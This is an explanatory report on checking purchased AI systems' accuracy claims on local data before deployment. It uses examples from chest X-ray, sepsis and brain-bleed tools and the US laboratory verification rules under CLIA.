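# Local verification of vendor AI performance claims before deployment

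## What a vendor's accuracy figure says, and what a local check adds

Local verification means testing a purchased AI system on the buyer's own cases, before anyone relies on its output, to see whether it performs as the vendor claims. The buyer, or deployer, is the organisation that uses the system. A vendor claim is a performance figure the vendor states, together with the conditions under which it was measured. The method comes from medical laboratories, which must confirm a manufacturer's figures on their own premises before they report patient results. Most of the evidence about purchased AI systems also comes from medicine.

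Any deployer can use the method if someone can mark the system's answers right or wrong. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, a company that sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, and the underlying model had been built only to classify academic writing. The FTC's final order bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence. A publisher or school could have found the problem earlier by running the detector on a few hundred of its own texts whose authorship it knew.

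### One tool, two sets of films

Later sections return to this invented example. A hospital buys a tool that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The vendor claims that the tool flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of non-cases unflagged (its specificity). To measure either figure, testers need a reference answer that they treat as correct for each case, such as the agreed reading of several radiologists.

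A doctor can't judge from these two figures alone how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present. A collapsed lung appeared in 20% of the vendor's test films, but it appears in 2% of the 40,000 chest films the hospital takes each year.

| Invented example | Vendor's films, per 1,000 | Hospital's films, one year |
|---|---|---|
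| Films with a collapsed lung | 200 | 800 |
| – flagged (90%) | 180 | 720 |
| – missed | 20 | 80 |
| Films without one | 800 | 39,200 |
| – flagged wrongly (5%) | 40 | 1,960 |
| All flags | 220 | 2,680 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 27% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. The tool is equally sensitive and specific in both columns; the hospital simply has far more healthy films on which to raise a false alarm. In general:

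positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the positive likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A flag multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by this ratio, raising them from 1:4 to 4.5:1 for the vendor's films and from 1:49 to roughly 1:2.7 for the hospital's.

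Vendors have a good reason to test on films with so many positive cases. At 2% prevalence, someone would have to collect and label about 10,000 films to obtain 200 collapsed lungs. Real claims resemble the invented one. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, lists a pneumothorax tool that its maker tested on 619 films, 139 of them positive (22%), with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 clearance papers for another tool, qXR-PTX-PE, list 201 positives among 613 scans (33%), a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 96.4%. On those test sets, about 75% of the first tool's flags and 93% of the second's were correct. At 2% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 17% and 35% would be correct.

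Results from hospitals with about that prevalence match the arithmetic. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, ran a Siemens product on the films of 499 consecutive patients, ten of whom had a pneumothorax. The software found seven and raised 23 false alarms, so 23% of its flags were correct. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a different product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. It found 19 of 21 cases and raised 21 false alarms, so 48% of its flags were correct. Much of the difference comes from specificity, which was 95% in the first study and 98% in the second, because when cases are rare, three points of specificity can nearly double the share of flags that are correct.

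Two other summary figures often appear in sales material, and neither shows what a deployer needs to know. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right. In the invented hospital, the tool would score 94.9%, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports an overall accuracy of 0.95 but a sensitivity of 0.48 for chest X-ray software in primary care.

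The second figure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Most such systems score each film and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC is a good sign, but the hospital will run the tool at one threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how many cases the tool will miss or how many false alarms it will raise at that setting. The success criterion for qXR-PTX-PE was an AUC above 0.95.

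### Why the same system performs differently elsewhere

The 27% assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the hospital's films as on the vendor's. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* teaches that both are stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts, but a deployer has to consider them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence. The invented hospital's prevalence is 18 points below the vendor's, so at the low end of that range its specificity would be 96.8%, and 36% of flags would be correct instead of 27%. Planning on this improvement would be rash, since most of the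 meta-analyses showed no significant link.

Differences between patients are the most obvious cause of such shifts. A large collapse is easier to see than a sliver of air at the top of the lung, so a hospital whose cases are mostly slivers will measure a lower sensitivity with the same software. Films without a collapse matter too, because some contain skin folds or tubing that resemble the edge of a collapsed lung. The effect of patient differences can be large. *The spectrum effect* also reports an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

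Equipment changes the image that the software receives. Basar and colleagues list the detector, image processing after capture, beam direction, and whether staff used a fixed machine or a portable one at the bedside. Slide scanners cause the same difficulty in pathology. An August 2026 interview in The Pathologist explains that new guidance recommends validating the scanner and the AI separately because the scanner adds its own variability. For systems that read records, the way staff fill them in has a similar effect. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists coding habits and documentation practices among the local artefacts to which diagnostic models are vulnerable.

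Sites also disagree about what counts as the condition. A CT scan shows small pockets of air that no one could see on an ordinary X-ray. Basar and colleagues counted a pneumothorax only if CT confirmed it and their readers judged it visible on the X-ray. They point to earlier work on another product, whose measured performance was lower when every CT finding counted, even though the software was the same.

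A hospital's working practices determine which patients' films the tool reads. Across Basar's four hospitals, the share of patients with a visible pneumothorax ranged from 0 of 299 to 17 of 250, although every patient had met the same entry condition of having a chest film and a CT scan close together. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (López Alcolea et al., 2024) reported a prevalence of 0.38% in films from an emergency department. At that prevalence, about 6% of the hypothetical tool's flags would be correct.

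A deployer can rarely tell in advance which of these causes will reduce a model's performance. Basar and colleagues saw performance vary between their hospitals but declined to attribute it to any one factor, because some sites had hardly any positive cases. *From bedside to bench* (2026) states more generally that models that do well in the population they came from will often do worse in another.

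### What a vendor must state before anyone can test the claim

To check a vendor's figure, the deployer has to reproduce the conditions under which it was measured, or at least know where its own conditions differ. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should report when they measure a diagnostic AI system's performance. The checklist was written for study authors, but it also works well as a buyer's list of questions for the vendor. Seven of its topics determine whether a local result can count for or against a claim. Suppose the invented hospital runs its own test and finds a sensitivity of 80%, ten percentage points below the vendor's claim.

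- *Population.* Where, when and how did the vendor find its cases? If the films came from adults and a third of the hospital's come from children, 80% may be what the tool always did on such a mixture.
- *Case mix.* The vendor should give the prevalence, the severity of the cases and the other conditions among the non-cases. Without the severity, the hospital cannot rule out that its collapses are just smaller.
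- *Reference answer.* Who decided, from what material? A claim measured against radiologists reading the film and a local test scored against CT are measurements of two different things.
- *Threshold.* In Niehoff's study the software reported findings that scored 6 or more out of 10, and sensitivity for pneumothorax was 0.70. Counting only scores of 10 took it down to 0.30, while specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.99. A sensitivity without its threshold could describe almost any point on the curve.
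- *Software version.* Niehoff and colleagues name theirs, VA23A. If the vendor measured one version and installed another, the hospital has tested a product for which no claim exists. The College of American Pathologists holds that updates to the machine-learning part of such software redefine how the training data relate to local data.
- *Equipment.* A vendor that tested only on fixed machines has made no claim about bedside films.
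- *Confidence interval.* This is the range of true values that fit the vendor's own result. Basar's 90% rests on 21 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 71% to 97%, so a local 80% would not contradict it. The same 90% from 200 cases would carry an interval of about 85% to 93%. A bare "90%" could be either.

Public documents often omit these details. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the FDA summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of the summaries, 47% gave no study design, 53% no sample size, 82% no number of sites and 96% no demographic breakdown. Only 24% gave a sensitivity. This last figure looks worse than it is because the list includes entire scanners, for which sensitivity may not be the natural measure, but that does not justify omitting sample sizes. In Japan, according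 to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026), 16 of 20 approved products came with a count of test cases but no breakdown of who the patients were.

The deployer will usually have to ask the vendor for the results and experimental design behind its accuracy figure. Laboratories take it for granted that they can do this, and Khatami, Hill and colleagues assume in *Measurement verification in the clinical laboratory* that the manufacturer will supply both on demand. A hospital that gets no answer can still measure how well the tool performs on its own films and judge whether that is good enough, but it cannot tell whether the vendor's figure was true.

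### Verification, validation, clearance and outcome trials

Verification means confirming on site that a system meets its stated performance, while validation means showing that it performs well enough for a particular use. ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a policy report from a society of laboratory professionals, makes the same distinction and recommends both before clinical deployment, for commercial and home-built systems.

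A system can meet its vendor's claims and still be unsuitable for the hospital. Suppose the invented tool achieves the claimed 90% and 95% on the hospital's films. It will then raise about seven flags a day, two right and five wrong, and miss 80 collapsed lungs a year. If a flag only moves a film up the radiologists' reading queue, five wrong ones a day do little harm. If each flag pages a surgeon, the hospital would probably switch the tool off within a month, even though the vendor's figures were accurate. Conversely, a tool that reaches 86% against a claim of 90% falls short of its specification but may be more than good enough for a department that needs 80%. Khatami and colleagues similarly warn that their own procedures may not be enough to show that an instrument is fit for its clinical purpose.

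Regulatory clearance doesn't show how accurate a product will be at a given site. FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE after finding it "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, whose stated sensitivity for pneumothorax was 89% and specificity 91%. The decision lets the company market the software for sorting a worklist, with the explicit limit that no one should use its results alone to make clinical decisions. A buyer should read the evidence, which came from hospitals across the United States, but it includes no measurements from the buyer's own machines and patients.

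A trial of patient outcomes goes further and tests whether people treated with the tool's help live longer, suffer fewer complications or go home in better health. Accurate flags don't guarantee any of these, for instance if the radiologists would have found the same collapses within minutes anyway. Such trials are scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on every AI device that FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome. They took the trial registrations from links in FDA's summary pages, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

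## How sold AI systems have performed when buyers tested them

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known local test of a purchased AI system was of a model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

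Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance cannot explain the gap. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases. An alert nearly doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas a flag from the invented hospital's tool would multiply the odds of a collapsed lung by 18.

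Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Later results fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that used diagnosis codes and measured an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. In another study it cites, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than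 guessing, when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment.

Epic disputed the Michigan result, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. That doesn't explain the low AUC, which is measured across all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a better objection, but if the claimed accuracy depends on tuning, the vendor should list tuning among the conditions of the claim. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The study reports the same number, but the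 model would have produced about 38 alerts for each of those patients.

### The revised model at five health systems

In 2022, Epic released a different model that each buyer can retrain on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems just after each had switched it on. They analysed 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Epic staff had told them in an online meeting that the model's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 in the company's own tests.

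| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

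Two of the four sites scored above Epic's range, one fell within it, and Michigan was just below. The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival. Sepsis that develops on the wards tends to affect patients who already have complicated illnesses, and is harder to predict. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, so the revised model's gains don't come only from a more lenient definition of sepsis.

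The 60% in the table somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model found. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model found 42% of Michigan's cases. The live alerts may also have improved the results, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed level after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

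A silent run, in which the system scores live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output, avoids this problem. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model this way for over five months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, after training it on about 250,000 earlier visits. The model met Epic's claim, with an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 new visits, 5,832 of them with sepsis. Dutta's team gives Epic's own figure as 0.84 to 0.88, slightly different from the one Wong's team received. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 20% of alerts were correct, compared with 14% to 20% in Epic's tests.

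In the same silent run, the model's AUC varied with the definition of sepsis. The 0.89 used Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model. With the same software and patients, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality reporting rules and 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. This spread of 0.09 is almost as wide as the spread between Wong's four health systems.

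The choice of patients had an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and including them made the ranking task easier. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. That figure is more relevant than the 0.89 to a hospital that wants the model for its wards.

Results also depend on what researchers count as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many count each patient once, for instance by using the highest score during the stay. Wong's team did this for the table above, but they also treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours. Measured that way, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and the share of correct alerts fell from 13% to 2%.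 A buyer who compares a per-patient claim with a per-prediction result will find a shortfall caused by the counting method rather than the site.

### Tools that look for bleeding in the brain

Bleeding inside the skull is easier to define than sepsis, because specialists can see it on a CT scan. Two neuroradiologists at a Danish hospital labelled 844 consecutive emergency head scans and disagreed about only two. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to test RAPID ICH version 1.0. Its FDA clearance listed a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%.

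The software found 55 of the 63 bleeds, a sensitivity of 87.3%. At the claimed sensitivity it would have found 56 or 57, so the difference is well within chance. But its specificity was only 74%. It raised 203 false alarms on these scans, compared with about 45 expected at the claimed specificity. A radiologist in the first year of training did better on both measures, with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 90.8%.

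Most of the false alarms had recognisable causes. Thickening of the membrane around the brain accounted for 71, harmless calcium deposits for 58, and earlier surgery or tumours for 24. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. The way test scans are selected may also affect specificity. In one earlier study of the same version, 52% of the scans showed a bleed and specificity was 95.3%. In another, on consecutive patients with suspected stroke, 12% of the scans showed a bleed and specificity was 84.4%. Someone has to assemble a set that is half bleeds, and may leave out difficult scans without one. A low share of bleeds doesn't itself cause false alarms. The Danish scans date from 2021, and the vendor has since released version 3.0, claiming 96.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which the Danish figures can't confirm or refute because they are for an earlier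 version.

Different products can also perform very differently on the same patients. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three tools at their vendors' default thresholds on 3,902 patients at a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of whom had a bleed. Aidoc's tool found 90.3% of the bleeds, with a specificity of 99.0%. The other two found 61.4% and 63.6%, and raised more than twice as many false alarms. All three had FDA clearance. An unusual mix of patients can't fully explain the weaker results, because one tool did well on the same patients, although the hospital's images may have suited that tool better.

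The two weaker vendors asked to remain anonymous, so readers can't compare the test results with those vendors' claims. Their tools' sensitivities were far below what published studies usually find. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pools 12 results for commercial tools and reports a sensitivity of 89.9%. The two tools' specificities, 97.2% and 97.5%, were slightly better than the pooled 95.1%, so their weakness was missed bleeds.

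Aidoc's tool, the best of the three, had a sensitivity nine points below the 99.2% that the company advertises on its website. The advertised figure comes from a test on 1,192 scans at a US academic hospital, 147 of them with a bleed, in which the tool's specificity was 96.8%. Part of the difference in sensitivity may come from how each test determined which scans showed a bleed. In the US test, radiologists adjudicated the scans on which Aidoc's tool and a competitor's disagreed. If nobody reread the rest, a bleed that both tools missed would have counted as a correct negative. In Stockholm, the researchers also reviewed every scan that either of two radiologists had reported as positive, so a bleed could count as missed even if no software had flagged it.

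Four products all performed well at a hospital in Seoul. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) reports how tools from JLK, Purple AI, Heuron and Coreline Soft did on 436 emergency head scans, 52 of which showed a bleed. Sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%, with no significant difference between products, and all the missed bleeds were small. However, the researchers had started with 615 scans, and the ones they left out included 71 with metal artefacts, 15 from patients who had had part of the skull removed, and two with bleeding tumours. Surgery and tumours were among the causes of false alarms in Denmark, so a hospital that runs such a tool on every head scan should expect more false alarms than Seoul had.

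An accurate tool may add little if radiologists already find nearly everything. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial triage tool on 9,954 head scans. According to Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists found 98.9% of bleeds with the tool and 98.6% without it, and the tool did not significantly change how quickly they reported.

### Small samples, definitions and selective publication

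A local result below the vendor's figure doesn't always mean the vendor's claim was false. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* reports a sensitivity of 80% for collapsed lungs in a random sample of outpatient films, using the developer's own threshold. The 95% interval runs from 45% to 100%, which is what detecting four out of five cases would produce. If the invented hospital got that result when testing its vendor's claim of 90%, it would have learned almost nothing about whether the claim was true.

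Even very large studies can include few cases of disease. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one commercial tool on 22,673 breast screening examinations from six Swiss sites. These included 130 cancers across three kinds of machine, an average of about 43 per kind. The study is good evidence that buyers should check the tool on their own machines, but its sensitivity figure for any one kind of machine is based on a few dozen women with cancer.

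The choice of reference answer can change an imaging result as much as it changed the sepsis results. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* reported 3,573 abnormalities on CT, of which radiologists could see 1,981 (55%) on the matching chest film. Software that found every visible abnormality and no others would have a sensitivity of 100% measured against the radiologists' reading of the films, but 55% measured against CT.

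Selective publication is harder to allow for, because it could work in either direction. A failure in a product that hundreds of hospitals use makes a prominent paper, while a hospital that confirms its vendor's figure has little to write about. Vendors have the opposite incentive. Aidoc promoted the Stockholm comparison in *Not All AI Is Equal* before the paper appeared, while its two competitors kept their names out of it. Coverage is also uneven across products. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found 32 studies of 13 products for brain bleeds, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7%, and four more products with no published studies. *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases*, an AuntMinnieEurope article, describes a smaller review in which 11 of 19 papers concerned a single product.

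Published studies of AI for detecting brain bleeds report high accuracy on average. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pools 51 studies of research and commercial systems, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Those averages could be too favourable. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* rates the certainty of such evidence as low and notes that its reviewers could not formally assess publication bias.

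These studies show that a cleared or widely used product can fall 20 points short of its claimed figure at one hospital, and that another can exceed its figure after local training. The Danish hospital could not have predicted its 203 false alarms from the vendors' own figures. The studies are not enough to calculate what share of purchased systems fall short of their claims.

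## How medical laboratories check a manufacturer's claims

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), laboratories in the United States must check a manufacturer's figures. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, gives the details. CLIA governs laboratories, so it doesn't cover software that reads X-rays or predicts sepsis. Several groups of doctors and laboratory scientists now want to extend this approach to clinical AI.

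### What the regulation requires

The regulation in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* distinguishes verifying a test's performance from establishing it. A laboratory verifies performance when it introduces an unmodified test that FDA has cleared or approved. The laboratory must show that it can achieve accuracy, precision and a reportable range comparable to the manufacturer's, and confirm that the manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patients.

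The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the CLIA programme, explains the practical steps in its guide *Verification of Performance Specifications*. To check the accuracy of a new cholesterol test, for example, staff run samples whose cholesterol level they already know, such as commercial control material or patients' blood that a trusted method has measured. The results must fall within the manufacturer's stated limits. To check precision, or how closely repeated results on the same sample agree, staff test the same samples several times in one run and again on other days, with different people operating the machine.

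The reportable range is the span of values over which the test gives accurate results. Staff test samples near both ends, and the laboratory may then report only values within the verified span. The reference interval is the range that holds the central 95% of results in a healthy population, and doctors use it to judge whether a patient's result is unusual. A laboratory may adopt the manufacturer's interval if it fits the age and sex of its patients, but must test some samples to confirm that it does.

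The manufacturer may supply a procedure and samples, but the laboratory director must approve the plan and the laboratory's own staff must take part. Each instrument needs its own check, even when a laboratory owns two of the same model. A laboratory also needs a new check when it starts to measure another substance on a machine it already uses. By the same logic, a hospital group would test an AI tool at every site. The invented hospital would also run a separate test before switching on a new feature, such as rib-fracture detection, in its collapsed-lung tool.

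A laboratory must establish a test's performance itself if it modifies a cleared test, develops its own, or buys one whose manufacturer states no performance figures. This includes finding the smallest amount of a substance that the test can detect and which other substances in a sample might distort the result. The regulation calls these analytical sensitivity and analytical specificity. They differ from the sensitivity and specificity of an AI system, which are the shares of cases and non-cases that it identifies correctly.

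The provision about missing figures would affect many AI products, since their public documents often omit such figures. If a vendor also refused to share its figures privately, a buyer following the laboratory rule would have to test the product as thoroughly as one it had built itself.

Neither the regulation nor the guide specifies how many samples to test. The guide leaves that decision to the laboratory's director and technical supervisor, and laboratories use protocols from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) to make it. Jansen Seheult of the Mayo Clinic tells Albert (2026) in the magazine CAP Today that the same information is missing for AI. Seheult thinks CLIA extends to the machine-learning parts of a laboratory test, as it did to earlier technologies such as gene sequencing, but that it doesn't specify how to design an accuracy study or how large to make it.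 Seheult would use the existing laboratory protocols with minor changes.

### The same checks for an AI system

| Laboratory item | Counterpart for an AI system | At the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with reference answers | Sensitivity and specificity on local films, against claims of 90% and 95% |
| Precision | Repeatability | Whether the same film gets the same answer twice |
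| Reportable range | Inputs the system can handle | Children's films, films from bedside machines |
| Reference interval | Thresholds and score distributions | Whether the vendor's threshold suits the scores of local films without a collapse |
| Modification | Local retuning or a changed prompt | Lowering the threshold to catch more collapses |

A laboratory that measures a value outside its verified range cannot report the number as it stands. AI software will often return a score for any image it receives, so the buyer may have to enforce the limits. If the vendor tested the software only on adults, a hospital should not use it on children's images until the hospital has tested it on a sample of them.

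The loosest match in the table is between reference intervals and the tool's threshold, because a reference interval describes healthy people, whereas a threshold determines which films the tool flags. But both can fail when the local population differs from the manufacturer's. If the hospital's films without a collapse tend to score higher than the vendor's did, the vendor's threshold will produce more false alarms than the vendor saw.

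AI systems can be modified to different degrees. Epic intends hospitals to retrain its revised sepsis model, so a regulator might not consider the retrained model modified. But Epic cannot have measured that model's accuracy in advance, so the hospital has to do so. Changing a language model's prompt, its written instructions, raises the same problem because different instructions can produce different answers.

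The regulation requires only laboratories that establish a test's performance to search for interfering substances, but a similar check is useful for AI buyers. They can list findings that the AI could mistake for its target, such as the calcium deposits that caused false alarms in the Danish study of brain scans, and make sure that the test cases include them.

The pathology department at the University of Texas Medical Branch checked Ibex Prostate, software that rates how likely a tissue slide is to contain cancer. Albert (2025) reports that Harshwardhan Thaker, the department's interim chair, and colleagues chose 318 slides from their archive, 104 with cancer and 214 without. The slides included very small cancers, unusual types, and benign tissue that resembles cancer. Thaker reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis. The software rated 91% of the cancer slides as high probability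 and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high.

Thaker reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%, but the two figures use different thresholds. The 100% counts both medium and high ratings as flags, while the 99% counts only high ones. The sensitivity was 91% when only high ratings counted. Thaker doesn't report how many benign slides the software rated medium, so the specificity can't be calculated for medium and high ratings together. The missing number matters because one of the department's pathologists sorts urgent cases by looking first at slides rated medium or high, and every benign slide among them takes up time.

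The software found all 104 cancers in the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 96.5% to 100%, so it might still miss three in every hundred. The department's pathologists read every slide anyway, so a miss would probably delay a diagnosis rather than prevent it.

### Proposals to extend the laboratory model

The idea of managing hospital AI with formal quality controls predates the current American proposals. *A Perspective on a Quality Management System for AI/ML-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Bartels, Dudink and colleagues, 2022) discussed the controls and responsibilities a hospital takes on when a model moves into clinical use. The group, at University Medical Center Utrecht, included staff from the center's central diagnostic laboratory.

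Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, argue that existing US rules cannot ensure that AI which supports clinical decisions is safe and effective at the bedside. They propose a framework, modelled on laboratory regulation (CLIA), that involves both the federal government and the hospital. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that they chose this model because the FDA evaluates products but does not oversee the bedside, while CLIA makes a director responsible for each laboratory's results and requires local verification, monitoring and outside review. The requirements are stricter for tests that are more complex or whose wrong results would do more harm.

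Such a framework could also cover AI that hospitals build for themselves. Weissman says most academic centres consider these systems exempt from FDA oversight. Herman would give companies that host clinical AI some of the responsibility, as CLIA does with commercial laboratories. About a week before this proposal appeared, a group led by researchers from Utah, Duke and Texas published a similar one, in which a modified version of CLIA would work alongside central regulation.

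Pathologists have concentrated on AI within their own laboratories. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) is a concept paper written for the College of American Pathologists (CAP) because laboratories had no formal guidelines for verifying or validating machine-learning systems. Its 15 recommendations cover the whole period of use, from assessing risk and choosing test data to controlling later changes and training staff. Hanna and his co-authors thought there was too little published evidence for a formal guideline. A year later Hanna told Albert that there was nearly enough, although the studies might be hard to combine because they use such different technology.

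The College's AI committee was also preparing a practical guide, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026. The guide does not appear to have been published. CAP's main web page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pathology*, did not list it in June 2026, but the page may have been out of date, since its newest dated item was from September 2025.

In the meantime, the committee's advice is stricter than the regulation's minimum for a cleared test. Albert reports that laboratories should carry out a full validation even when the FDA has cleared the tool. Committee member Nicholas Spies recommends checking the tool at least as rigorously as an ordinary laboratory test, and warns that even this may not reveal biases, rare cases, changes in the patient population or the effect on care.

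In *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026), the Digital Pathology Association recommends validating the slide scanner and the AI separately, and also running studies that compare the AI's results across different scanners. If the same slide gets a different answer on a second scanner, the vendor's figure applies only to the first. In the invented hospital, comparing films from the fixed and bedside X-ray machines would serve the same purpose.

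Professional bodies disagree about whether the law should mention AI. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for comments on updating CLIA. *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, a briefing from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists AI that helps to interpret results among the topics and gives September 14 as the deadline. The agencies have not yet proposed any changes (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026).

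In comments to the agencies, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) asked that AI tools meet the same validation and monitoring standards as laboratory tests. In its position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, ADLM calls on Congress to name AI explicitly in CLIA and on federal agencies to develop verification guidelines with laboratory experts. The statement does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots.

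CAP wants the regulations to stay neutral about technology. It argues in *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) that the existing rules let laboratories adopt new tools while maintaining accuracy. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2025) gives this view some support, concluding that CAP's current requirements can guide the use of machine learning in molecular cancer testing. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) stresses that validation depends heavily on the type of test, the specimen and the clinical use, which is a reason to doubt that one set of instructions could suit all AI.

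CAP and ADLM agree that vendors must disclose more. CAP says laboratories cannot adequately validate a system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. In an earlier response to the US health department, CAP listed what buyers need, including the data used to develop the model, its measured performance, its limitations and the features a customer can change. ADLM wants developers to give laboratories the data and technical resources to verify performance independently. This disclosure would probably help buyers more than a mention of AI in the law, because even a laboratory that accepts its duty to test can't reproduce a vendor's conditions without knowing them.

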